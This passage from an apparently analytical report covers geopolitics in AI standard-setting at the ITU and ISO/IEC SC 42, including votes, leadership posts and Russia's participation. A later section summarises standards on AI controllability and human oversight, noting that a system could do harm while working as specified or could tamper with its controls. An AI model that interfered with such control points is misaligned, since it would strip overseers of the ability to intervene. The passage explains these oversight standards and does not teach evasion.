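### Cameras on street lights

Chinese companies had more success with surveillance equipment. *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (Gross, Murgia and Yang, 2019) reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the firms proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. One draft covered the storage of facial features, including race and skin colour, and suggested uses such as finding suspects in a crowd and checking whether employees had come to work.

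In June 2019 the ITU approved a Recommendation, proposed by ZTE and China Telecom, on "smart" street lights that can carry cameras and other equipment. It is less clear how much of the facial-recognition draft was included in a published standard.

Developing countries often base their rules on ITU Recommendations, and a company whose product already fits the standard has an advantage when a city invites bids.

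New IP was a far larger project than a street light, and it met far more resistance, probably in part because it threatened an existing organisation whose engineers had the expertise and motive to read the proposal closely. Privacy and human rights groups rarely attend ITU study groups, so nobody with a comparable stake was watching the work on surveillance. A proposal that matters a good deal for people's safety or freedom can therefore pass with little argument if the people it affects are not represented.

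### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

Washington was still concerned about the facial-recognition proposals years later. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House named the ITU among the international bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks. It complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

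China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) three days later. In it, China supported making the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, and called on the ITU, ISO and the IEC to help speed up technical standards on safety, industry and ethics. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, so China was not relying on the existing bodies alone.

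Neither China nor the United States proposed to leave the ITU, but they disagreed about its purpose, and each preferred an arrangement that suited it. China has many partners among developing countries, which hold most of the votes in a UN body. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and they have more influence where companies draft standards and governments play a smaller role.

### What the ITU had agreed about AI before Doha

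The United States helped write the resolution it later wanted to restrict. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a November 2026 opinion piece by Anthony Rutkowski in CircleID, traces the text to proposals that the United States, Canada and European governments made at the 2022 conference in Bucharest.

The ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) is narrow. Governments asked the ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) within its "mandate and core competencies". In practice this means using AI to make networks more efficient and building the networks that AI services need. The resolution also supports AI for Good, the ITU's programme of summits and projects on useful applications of AI. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance".

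China tried to add AI safety to the ITU's standards work in 2024. Before the standardisation assembly in New Delhi, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional group of governments, submitted *New Res (AI)*, a draft resolution on AI safety and trustworthiness. It lists a China Telecom employee as the lead contact, with assistance from India, Malaysia and Iran. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) followed a day later. Australia also belongs to the Telecommunity, so it was backing a rival to its own region's draft.

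The assembly adopted a compromise, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), and all three texts are public.

| | Asia-Pacific draft | Australian, Canadian and US draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ensuring AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications | AI in support of telecommunications | AI in support of telecommunications |
| Main task for study groups | Write Recommendations, assessment procedures and tools on AI safety and trustworthiness | Continue applying AI to telecommunications | Continue applying AI to telecommunications, including in guidelines and assessment procedures |
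| Studies of AI risk, adversarial attacks and bias | Yes | No | No |
| "Trustworthiness" | Throughout | Absent | Twice, both in the preamble |
| Limit on the work | None beyond telecommunications | "Mandates and core competencies" | "Mandates" |
| ISO and IEC | Not mentioned | Their joint committee, JTC 1, is developing AI standards | Partners of the ITU |

In the compromise, the American side got its title and main instruction adopted almost word for word. China and its partners got a longer list of topics, including energy and the Internet of Things, and the removal of "core competencies". Where the Asia-Pacific draft called for "tools on AI safety and trustworthiness", the adopted text calls for tools that improve the "efficiency and capabilities" of telecommunications. The Internet Society concluded that several proposals had suggested a broad scope for AI standards and that the assembly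 had limited it.

The Chinese-led draft was less ambitious than its title, so US opposition to it was not necessarily an attempt to block AI safety work at the ITU. Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft New Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024) defines safety as AI operating "without posing intolerable or unacceptable risks" in telecommunications. That would cover an AI system that manages a mobile network and accidentally cuts off emergency calls, but not obviously a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, unless delegates read "telecommunications/ICTs" very broadly. The American side may have feared that broad reading, because almost every AI product runs on a computer network.

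The United States submitted its 2024 draft under President Biden, so the American position was also not unique to President Trump.

### The ITU does more than Resolution 214 describes

The ITU's work on AI had grown well beyond network efficiency by the time governments returned to the subject in 2026. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council in March, counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. In 2024, the Asia-Pacific draft put the number of standards at over 220. Part of the increase may come from counting "related publications", but the ITU's AI work is clearly growing.

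Some of the newer standards work is relevant to safety. Study Group 17, which handles security, is writing standards on threats to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), on frameworks for trusting them, and on managing their identities. It would be easier to investigate an agent that misbehaves if there were an agreed way to tell which company's agent is making a request and whether someone has tampered with it.

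Other parts are plainly about governance. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office provide the secretariat for a UN scientific panel on AI and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The ITU also trains officials through a course on AI governance, which began in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries. Participants draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries.

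The Secretary-General justified all this by citing mandates from "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions". The secretariat could therefore base governance work on other resolutions, as long as Resolution 214 did not forbid it.

Many developing countries want more of this help. At the ITU's development conference in Baku in 2025, Egypt proposed a resolution on technical assistance and training. Members adopted it after more than ten days of negotiation over 12 formal sessions, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

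### Six proposals for Doha

Governments could rewrite Resolution 214 at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Rutkowski counts six proposals to amend the resolution, from the United States, Australia, the African and Arab groups, the European group CEPT, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

The American proposal would have changed the most. According to the summary on CircleID, it would have removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout. The Trump administration uses that term for all AI under an executive order of September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*. The change therefore would not have limited the resolution to superhuman systems, though other countries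 might well have read it that way. The ITU would also have been using a different term from the one in its earlier resolutions.

The United States now wanted to prohibit specific kinds of work, which would have gone much further than its 2024 position that the ITU should concentrate on networks. Taken literally, the ban could have ended the ITU's governance course and its role in the UN dialogue. It would probably not have affected Study Group 17's standards, unless an opponent argued that trust frameworks for AI agents were a form of governance.

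The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asks for no change to the ITU's Constitution and Convention, and argues that members could set a new direction "more effectively and efficiently" by revising resolutions. The ITU's list of the American documents, also titled *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), dates the AI proposal to 25 October, so other delegations had about two weeks to study it before the conference opened.

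Rutkowski calls the other five proposals "modest". He wanted to keep the existing resolution, so he had some reason to make the American text look like the outlier. But Australia's aims do seem limited. Kim Eun-ju (2026), in *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합*, describes an Australian proposal to make AI for Good more transparent and financially sustainable, with closer oversight by the ITU Council. Kim, who worked at the ITU until 2025, reports that by January 2026 the organisation had carried out only 40.3 per cent of the UN inspectors' recommendations it had accepted, the lowest rate of 28 agencies. That record alone could lead a government to want tighter control of the AI programme.

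Kim also confirms that the American delegation opposed a larger ITU role in regulating and controlling AI. According to Kim, members had to choose whether the ITU should work on telecommunications standards and help for developing countries, or on AI policy in general. Without the wording of the joint proposal, it's hard to say how far China, India and Viet Nam wanted the ITU to move towards general AI policy. China's 2025 plan suggests that it would welcome a larger UN role, but India and Viet Nam had their own reasons for signing, so the joint text was probably milder than one China would have written alone.

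### An outcome behind a login

The conference ended on 27 November. That day, the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, but only authorised users can open them. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, but the public cannot yet compare the new AI text with the six proposals, as it can for 2024.

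The available summaries are consistent with more than one outcome. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI. The United States objected to work on governance, regulation and ethics, so the expansion may not be a defeat for it. A resolution that called for many more technical standards but banned governance work would expand the ITU's work on AI and still give the United States most of what it wanted.

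ITU conferences normally settle resolutions by agreement, so a full prohibition and a clear mandate for AI governance are both unlikely. African and Arab states had little reason to accept a prohibition that would end help their officials were using. The result is probably a compromise like the one in 2024, though this is a guess until the ITU publishes the text. The main points to check are whether AI work must still be "related to" telecommunications, whether "core competencies" survived, and whether any kind of work is expressly excluded.

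### Are the open battles fading?

A week before the conference ended, Alexander argued that overt battles over internet governance between democracies and authoritarian Russia and China "appear to be fading" and that the United States had largely prevailed. Democracies had done well in the leadership elections.

The ITU's recent handling of internet issues is good evidence for this. New IP is gone, and in 2024 the assembly settled every cybersecurity resolution at working-group level, which the Internet Society took as a sign of unprecedented cooperation. In Doha, 158 of the 179 states attending signed the Final Acts. By contrast, at a 2012 conference on the ITU's telecommunications treaty, 55 countries, including the United States, refused to sign because of disputes that were largely about the internet.

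When members of the 2024 assembly could not agree on a resolution, they often avoided a fight by approving a short "action" that asked a study group to continue its existing work. Proposals on digital identity and on quantum-resistant encryption both ended this way. This was useful because the technical work could continue without any member having to concede the principle.

But some governments still wanted to reopen the old questions in 2026. Proposals for Doha covered IP-based networks, internet identifiers, the security of the domain name system and the economics of connecting networks. Some called for new negotiations on the treaty that had divided members in 2012. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) says the society is "actively challenging" proposals that could affect the internet's underlying architecture. The ITU's closing announcement did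 not explain how members had resolved these disputes.

AI fits Alexander's argument least well. The American text for Doha was more confrontational than the one for New Delhi, and the United States appears to have had less support. Australia and Canada had signed its 2024 draft, but in 2026 Australia and the Europeans submitted their own proposals. If Rutkowski is right that those proposals were modest, the disagreement over AI no longer neatly divides democracies from their rivals. Europe and the United States could cooperate on electing people, as Alexander notes, and still disagree about what those people should work on.

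So far nobody has lost a seat over the dispute about scope, and it does not seem to have slowed the study groups. But it has narrowed the subject matter. Members reached agreement in 2024 by taking "safety" out of the text, and what remains is mostly about AI in networks. American and Chinese engineers can probably work together on the security of AI agents in the ITU's Study Group 17. If they proposed a general test for dangerous abilities in AI models, delegates would first have to settle whether the ITU was allowed to discuss it, and one determined government could keep that question open for years.

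## The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI: who sits, who leads and how they vote

Governments at the ITU still disagree about whether AI safety falls within its remit. ISO and the IEC avoided most of that dispute by creating a subcommittee, SC 42, for AI as a whole. Its scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", and it also advises other ISO and IEC committees that need AI standards for hospitals, factories or banks. The American, Chinese and Russian standards bodies have all been voting members, so SC 42 is the most direct test of whether rivals can keep working together on AI.

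### Founded in Russia, launched in China, run from the United States

JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok. Slides from Moscow State University date the decision to October 2017. JTC 1 appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair, and ANSI took on the secretariat. SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, and ISO and the IEC completed its formal approval that May, according to the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022).

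The United States already had sanctions on Russia over Crimea, and in April 2018 it was threatening new tariffs on Chinese goods. Russia and China still hosted the founding meetings of a committee that Americans would run.

SC 42 had one early dispute about scope, over the ISO technical management board's exclusion of "societal concerns" from its work. SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a history of its meetings, records that members meeting in Beijing asked for the exclusion to be removed, arguing that the term was very broad and partly covered matters within JTC 1's remit. The board agreed in 2018. Without that change, SC 42 might have had to argue over every project on bias or ethics, much as ITU delegates argue over "governance".

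### From 47 national bodies to 75

In December 2020 ISO listed 31 P-members and 16 observers. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the total had grown to 50 by September 2022 and reached 75 in September 2025, with 49 P-members and 26 observers. About a third are from developing countries.

The earlier figures are inconsistent. The 2022 plan gives 33 P-members and 17 observers in one place, and 35 and 15 in another. The second pair is probably right, because the plan also names the members, and the lists contain 35 and 15 countries. SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives 40 P-members on one page and 45 on the next. These discrepancies seem to come from numbers missed when the plans were updated.

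Only P-members vote on new projects. If all 35 P-members had voted in 2022, an opponent would have needed 11 allies to block a project, while with all 49 voting it would need 16. The growth in P-membership has made it harder for any one country, including the United States, to block new work.

SC 42 had published 14 documents by September 2022, 32 by September 2024 and 40 by September 2025, when another 61 projects were under way. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend a typical plenary, half of them online.

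### American officers and Chinese editors

The business plans also list who holds each post. The table counts the chair, the committee manager, and working group convenors and secretaries, including convenors from partner committees in joint groups.

| Country | Posts in 2022 | Posts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| Ireland | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 |
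| China | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 0 | 1 each |
| Russia | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 19 |

China's one post is convenor of Working Group 5, which handles computing methods, hardware and ways to measure how well AI models perform. The group began in Beijing in 2018 as a study group under a Chinese convenor, Tangli Liu. Ning Sun, also from China, took over in April 2022 and still held the post in September 2025. Convenors' terms last at most three years, so SC 42 has presumably reappointed her at least once. Her group's 2025 roadmap puts a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) at least five years away, which looks slow.

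China has a larger role in drafting. Of the 29 projects with named editors in the 2022 plan, Chinese experts edited or co-edited five, including one on keeping automated AI systems controllable. An American co-edited one. The body that proposes a project usually nominates its editor, so these numbers mostly reflect who had proposed projects. The gap may have narrowed by October 2024, when SC 42 re-appointed editors to 27 posts. Two posts went to China and two to the United States, though that list leaves out editors who did not need re-appointment.

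Americans therefore run the meetings, while Chinese experts have done at least as much of the writing. Neither role gives a country control, because an editor has to write down what the working group agreed and a chair has to accept a consensus even when his own country dislikes it. But both countries would lose something by leaving, which probably helps keep them in the subcommittee.

Diab's term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and term limits probably prevent him from serving another. China and Russia will have a vote in JTC 1 on his successor. SC 42 has had only one chair, so its members have not yet had to agree on a replacement.

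### Russia has a vote, but no posts

In September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia's national body, GOST R, was a P-member of SC 42 and Ukraine's was an observer. Russia could therefore vote on new AI projects while Ukraine could not, although both could vote on finished drafts. National bodies choose their own status, so this was unlikely to be a slight against Ukraine, which might not have wanted a P-member's duties while under attack.

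No Russian appears in the 2022 plan's lists of officers and editors. SC 42's history of its meetings names many former officers, and the editors it re-appointed in 2019 and 2020, and none of them was Russian either. Russia therefore had no leading post in SC 42 to lose after the invasion, which makes SC 42 a weak test of whether a country at war can keep its posts.

Russia lost its turn as host. SC 42 had planned to meet in St Petersburg in October 2021, but the pandemic forced the meeting online. Its later schedule gave new dates to Salerno and Sydney, which had missed their turns for the same reason, but not to St Petersburg. The omission may not have been political, because Montreal also dropped off the schedule and nobody was trying to isolate Canada.

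Russia's current status is harder to establish because SC 42's plans for 2024 and 2025 give membership totals without naming the members, but indirect evidence suggests that Russia is still a P-member. Its national AI standards committee, TC 164, is the "mirror" of SC 42, which means it follows the international work and prepares Russia's position, according to slides from Moscow State University (2024). TC 164 was still active in December 2025, when it organised the AI section of a Moscow conference on IT standards (Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025)). Russia also still attends JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, as a P-member.

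Membership of the parent committee does not guarantee a seat in the subcommittee. Under the rules on inactive members, GOST R could have dropped to observer status by missing ballots and meetings. This is probably the most likely way for Russia to lose its vote in SC 42, and it could happen without any discussion of Ukraine.

### What Russian experts do there

The Russian accounts contain more about using SC 42's standards than about writing them. According to the same institute, Andrey Khramtsovsky, an expert in TC 164's subcommittee on data, gave a seminar in June 2024 on the progress of an international standard on data quality for machine learning and on aligning Russian standards with it. SC 42 published that standard the following month. Khramtsovsky was evidently following the work closely, but the institute does not mention any Russian contribution to the text.

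Two SC 42 standards became the basis of Russian national standards that took effect on 1 May 2026. One covers how to assess an AI system's impact on people, and the other covers what information about a system should be available to its users and auditors. Tatiana Ershova (2026) reports in *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session* that the Institute of the Information Society translated both, the second with Volgograd State University, and that TC 164 submitted them. A German edited the international text of the first, and an Austrian edited the second.

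The same news page reprints an editorial in which Ershova describes Russia as in "a formidable military confrontation with the high-tech West" and praises scientists who develop weapons. Her institute evidently sees no conflict between this view and adopting Western-edited AI standards. That is mildly encouraging, since shared terms and methods can spread even between countries that regard each other as enemies, but it is a fairly modest form of cooperation, because Russia could adopt the standards without speaking to the people who wrote them.

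Sergey Garbuk, the chair of TC 164, worked with Indian partners on methods for testing AI, and HSE University in Moscow described a plan to promote those methods in ISO, the IEC and the ITU. India would be a useful partner because it has several project editors in SC 42, while Russia seems to have none. It is unclear whether any of this work reached SC 42.

SC 42's meeting records also don't show whether Russian experts attend, because they list only people who receive a post or a task. At the 2024 plenaries in Seoul and Versailles, these included experts from Uganda and Turkey but no Russians. Russians could still have listened, or spoken in a working group, without being listed. SC 42 now lets people join its plenaries remotely, so Russian experts don't need a visa to attend.

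One possible exception is Kirill Tulenev. The commerce committee, ISO/TC 154, appointed two liaison representatives to SC 42 in 2026, and he is presumably the Russian nominee. But a liaison represents another committee rather than a country, and cannot vote.

### Chengdu, November 2025

JTC 1's own meetings provide better evidence of who turns up. The attendance list for its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, China, shows 27 P-members, including the United States, China, Russia, Belarus and Iran (ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025)). SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, reports in *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* that China sent 29 experts out of more than 100 delegates.

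At this meeting in China, JTC 1 appointed an American, Laura Lindsay, as its next chair, for 2027 to 2029. The management boards of ISO and the IEC still had to approve her. JTC 1 also created a group on neuromorphic computing (chips that imitate the structure of the brain), which China had promoted (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

This is very normal for an international meeting, but the timing was favourable because Washington and Beijing were easing their trade dispute that month. Russia's attendance was less of a one-off, since it had also attended the meetings in Singapore that May (ISO/IEC JTC 1's *5-9 May 2025, Singapore* (2025)) and São Paulo the following May (ISO/IEC JTC 1's *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026)). Ukraine is missing from all three attendance lists.

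The European Commission, which proposes the EU's sanctions on Russia, attended all three meetings as a liaison organisation, alongside Russians. Three years earlier, DIN had asked the Commission whether German experts could lawfully meet Russians at ISO.

SC 42 has also avoided the visa problem that hurt China in the WAPI dispute, whether deliberately or not. It held its second plenary in California in October 2018, but has not met in person in the United States or China since. It has met in Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, and then in Sydney, probably in late 2025, according to MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

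### How members voted in Seoul and Versailles

At the end of each plenary, SC 42 passes a set of resolutions. It records which national bodies objected or abstained, and otherwise treats a resolution as unanimous. Members passed 33 of 34 resolutions without objection in Seoul in April 2024 (SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)) and 25 of 34 in Versailles in October 2024 (SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)).

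In ten of the 68 resolutions, SC 42 asked its committee manager to launch a new-project ballot. These ten are the most useful for studying rivalry because each proposal had a nominated editor from a particular country or organisation.

| Meeting | Proposed project | Editor from | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Measuring performance on classification and similar tasks | China and United States | None |
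| Seoul | AI systems that need few resources | South Korea | United States |
| Seoul | AI terms for healthcare | OECD | None |
| Seoul | Measuring uncertainty in AI systems | Germany | None |
| Versailles | Describing machine-learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States |
| Versailles | Removing personal identities from training data | India | United States |
| Versailles | Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
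| Versailles | Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Versailles | Teams of humans and machines | Japan | None |
| Versailles | Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

The United States objected to four of the six proposals in Versailles, including the Chinese one. Four objections chosen at random would have included the Chinese proposal two times out of three, so the American objection to it is weak evidence of rivalry.

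The United States opposed all four proposals from China and India and neither of the other two. Four objections spread at random over the six proposals would fall this way one time in fifteen. Grouping China and India makes the pattern look more suspicious, but there was no obvious reason to group them before seeing the votes. The United States was treating India as a technology partner in 2024, and its only objection in Seoul had been to a project from South Korea, an ally.

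SC 42's earlier decisions also suggest that the United States was not simply hostile to India. In Seoul, SC 42 registered preliminary work by the same two Indian editors on removing identities from data and on reliability, and nobody objected. Six months later, the United States opposed turning these subjects into full projects. It may have thought the drafts were not ready or overlapped with existing standards, but the resolutions don't include reasons.

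The British record points the same way. The United Kingdom also opposed four of the six new proposals in Versailles, three of them the same as the Americans. It objected to two changes of timetable as well, which made six objections in all. Three Western allies joined the United States against an Indian proposal, while only one joined it against the Chinese proposal. (Another seven members abstained on the Chinese one, more than on any other, so enthusiasm for it was limited.)

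A likely explanation is that some members thought SC 42 was taking on too much. The subcommittee's plans repeatedly list balancing new projects with the quality of existing ones as a challenge, and after Versailles it reported setting up a group on best practice for new proposals. A delegation worried about workload would object to many proposals, wherever they came from.

Neither China nor Russia objected or abstained in either meeting. China had experts and officers present, so it presumably supported everything or saw no reason to oppose it. Russia's position is less clear, because it may have consented or may not have attended.

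### What the votes can and cannot show

American objections did not stop the work. By September 2025 SC 42's list of new projects included model description and the quality of generative AI output, which look like the Chinese proposal and one of the Indian ones. The South Korean project was also under way. The other two Indian proposals are harder to trace, though "resilience assessment", also on the list, might be the reliability proposal under a new name.

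So the country with the chair and the secretariat can oppose a Chinese project, lose, and keep administering the committee that develops it. This follows from the rules, which governments do not always respect, though the United States apparently did here. A plenary objection is a fairly mild form of opposition, however. National bodies vote on the project itself in a later ballot, and SC 42 does not publish how the Americans voted in those ballots.

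The Chinese and American co-editors, Lingzhong Meng and Michael Thieme, are better evidence of cooperation. By 2022 they were editing a document on measuring how well AI systems classify things. In 2024 their proposal to extend that work to other tasks passed without objection, and it was still on Working Group 5's roadmap in September 2025. They kept working together while Washington tightened controls on AI chip sales to China. This one example shows that such collaboration is possible, but not how common it is. Performance measurement is also a subject on which the two governments have few reasons to disagree.

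Two meetings six months apart are also weak evidence of a trend. Both took place before Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2025 his administration told its officials to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. Any effect of that instruction on how ANSI behaves in SC 42 would show in the resolutions from Delhi and later meetings. It would be useful to check whether ANSI begins to object more often to Chinese-edited projects than to others.

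### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

SC 42's European members also get AI standards from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that cut ties with GOST R in 2022. To avoid writing everything twice, CEN shares work with ISO under the 1991 Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC shares work with the IEC under the 2016 Frankfurt Agreement. In a joint project, one side leads the drafting and the members of both vote on the text in parallel. If both approve, the same document becomes an international and a European standard.

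Russia sits on the international committee, SC 42, but not on the European one, JTC 21, so its influence on a joint standard depends on which committee leads. If SC 42 leads, Russian experts can join the working group, read each draft, comment and vote, and the result may become a European standard. If JTC 21 leads, most of the drafting happens in a committee whose papers Russians may not see. GOST R can then comment and vote only when the text reaches SC 42, after the main decisions have usually been made.

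The choice of leader can therefore keep Russia out of the drafting without anyone proposing to exclude it. The Europeans had enough votes to influence such choices. In 2022, by a count of the member list, 18 of SC 42's 35 P-members also belonged to CEN and CENELEC.

However, European leadership also weakens the United States and China, since neither belongs to CEN or CENELEC. Large American and Chinese companies can partly get around this through their European subsidiaries, whose staff can join a national committee in a country such as Germany or Ireland. Russian companies have fewer such options under sanctions. But moving AI work to JTC 21 would be a clumsy way to punish Russia, because the Americans would object too.

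SC 42 has had trouble with the agreements, probably for reasons largely unrelated to the war. Its 2022 plan lists their "applicability" as a challenge of the previous year and reports it as resolved. The challenge appears again in the 2024 and 2025 plans, and in 2025 SC 42 was still discussing it with JTC 1's leaders and the staff of ISO and the IEC. None of the three plans mentions Russia when describing the problem. One difficulty may be that SC 42 belongs to ISO and the IEC jointly, while each agreement covers only one of them.

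SC 42 and JTC 21 have cooperated in the meantime. In late 2022, after the European suspension of Russia, SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two could develop together. By 2025 they were working together on "a considerable number of projects". One is a series on functional safety, which means preventing machines from injuring people when a component, such as an AI system, fails. SC 42, JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee planned to hold a joint ballot on it.

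Joint work of this kind undermines the European ban on sharing working documents with Russians. A joint draft goes to all of SC 42's members for comment, so GOST R can read it if it is still a member. The Europeans could prevent this only by keeping their AI drafts out of SC 42, which would also keep the drafts from the Americans, the Japanese and everyone else whose comments they want.

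## What the subcommittee has written on AI safety

American, Chinese and Russian standards bodies stayed in SC 42 through years of sanctions and trade disputes, but this helps AI safety only if the documents the subcommittee produces are useful. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue that reproduces the documents' official summaries, lists 45 that have been published. Most concern data, vocabulary or the quality of ordinary AI products. A few cover controlling AI systems, testing them, or managing the companies that build them.

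The subcommittee's documents vary in legal weight, and a full International Standard has the highest standing. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, and it may contain requirements. A Technical Report (TR) only provides information.

### TS 8200 and the ability to intervene

SC 42's most direct attempt to keep AI under control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its editor, Xiaoqi Cao, came from China, while Americans chaired and administered the subcommittee.

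Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if someone or something outside it can intervene in how it works. For this, the system must be able to show the controller what state it is in, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The designers first identify the agent's possible states, such as waiting, checking an invoice, sending money and being paused. Each state should last long enough for someone to test it, and qualified people should be able to observe it, for example through logs. The designers then provide control points, such as a pause button, where a controller can act on the system. An accountant might have access to the control points for pausing the agent and cancelling queued payments, but not those for altering the model.

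TS 8200 treats the handover to the accountant as a risk in its own right, because she may not know which payments the agent has already started. The designers should reduce this uncertainty, keep the handover reasonably quick and simple, and test that the agent reaches the paused state. They should also think carefully about irreversible effects, since pausing the agent does not bring back money it has already sent.

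A "safe state" is one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state counts as unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain. A system that works exactly as specified can therefore still be unsafe. A system can also fail without entering an unsafe state, and ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly blocks a loan.

This distinction is useful for advanced AI. Many people who worry about powerful models fear one that performs its task very well and does harm along the way. A designer who looked only for malfunctions would miss that harm.

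The method in TS 8200 starts from a list of states, which is a serious limitation for deep-learning models. The drafters acknowledged that nobody can determine all the outputs of such a model in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Engineers can write a fairly complete list for a lift, and perhaps for the invoice agent, but not for a general-purpose agent that writes and runs its own code.

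TS 8200 also allows the controller to be "another external agent" rather than a person, so a second AI system that watches the first would qualify. The document treats the AI and the machinery for controlling it as two connected systems, which is sensible as long as the AI cannot tamper with the machinery.

The project started on 11 August 2021. According to ISO/IEC, members voted on the final draft between 26 December 2023 and 20 February 2024. The 34-page document came out on 10 April 2024, four months before its deadline.

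The argument changed little in those 32 months. In ISO/IEC's summary of the original proposal, the concern was risk to "end-users", and a handover of control "should be easily executable". The published introduction covers the broader "users and other persons", but qualifies the quick and simple handover with "ideally". These changes may be an editor's small improvements rather than the result of negotiation. Either way, a Chinese-edited text on controlling AI kept its substance as it passed through an American-run subcommittee.

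### Human oversight

TS 8200 does not specify who does the controlling. A second project, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), or 42105 for short, covers control and monitoring by people. Its editor, Takashi Egawa of Japan, is building on a Chinese colleague's work on TS 8200. Two weeks after TS 8200 came out, SC 42 added the sentence "This document extends ISO/IEC TS 8200" to the scope of 42105, and no member objected.

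Progress has been slow. According to ISO/IEC, the project started on 21 August 2023 and the committee draft went out for comment 16 months later. The enquiry ballot opened in November 2025. By June 2026 the project had reached the final-draft stage, a couple of months before the 36-month deadline at which ISO cancels late projects. The document will be a full International Standard, which ranks above TS 8200, but it consists of guidance, so a company that ignores it will not have broken a requirement.

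### Certifying the company

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. It works like ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management.

A developer that wants to comply first decides which parts of its business to cover. It adopts a policy, makes named people responsible, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then chooses controls for those risks, checks them against a list in an annex, and justifies any listed controls it leaves out. It must then audit itself, report the results to senior management, and correct what went wrong. An outside auditor can then examine this work and issue a certificate.

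ISO/IEC 42006, whose editor is German, covers auditors of AI management systems. It adds requirements to the general rules for certification bodies so that these auditors are competent and consistent. SC 42 published it in July 2025, 19 months after 42001. In the interim, auditors could issue certificates without agreed rules specific to AI.

Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. IBM later obtained one for its Granite models. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, which is doubtful because companies had been able to seek one for a year by then.

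It is harder to establish which leading Chinese developers hold certificates. The handbook names none, but it is not a survey of AI developers, since one of its few examples is Changi Airport in Singapore.

A certificate shows that an auditor found the required routines in place, but not that the company's models are safe or even that the auditor tested one. ISO 9001 certificates have the same limit, since a factory can hold one while consistently making a mediocre product. The company decides how much risk to accept, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Two developers could reach opposite decisions about releasing a model with the same dangerous ability and both remain certified, as long as each had assessed the risk and documented its reasons. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products.

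Certification still has some value for rivals. If an American and a Chinese developer were both certified, each would know that the other had somebody responsible for AI risk, kept records and investigated its failures. That would make it easier to ask sensible questions after an accident.

On 18 March 2026 the text of 42001 became a European standard, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026). The European bodies adopted it even though they had cut ties with Russia's GOST R in 2022 and GOST R was a voting member of SC 42 when the subcommittee wrote it.

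### Preventing physical harm

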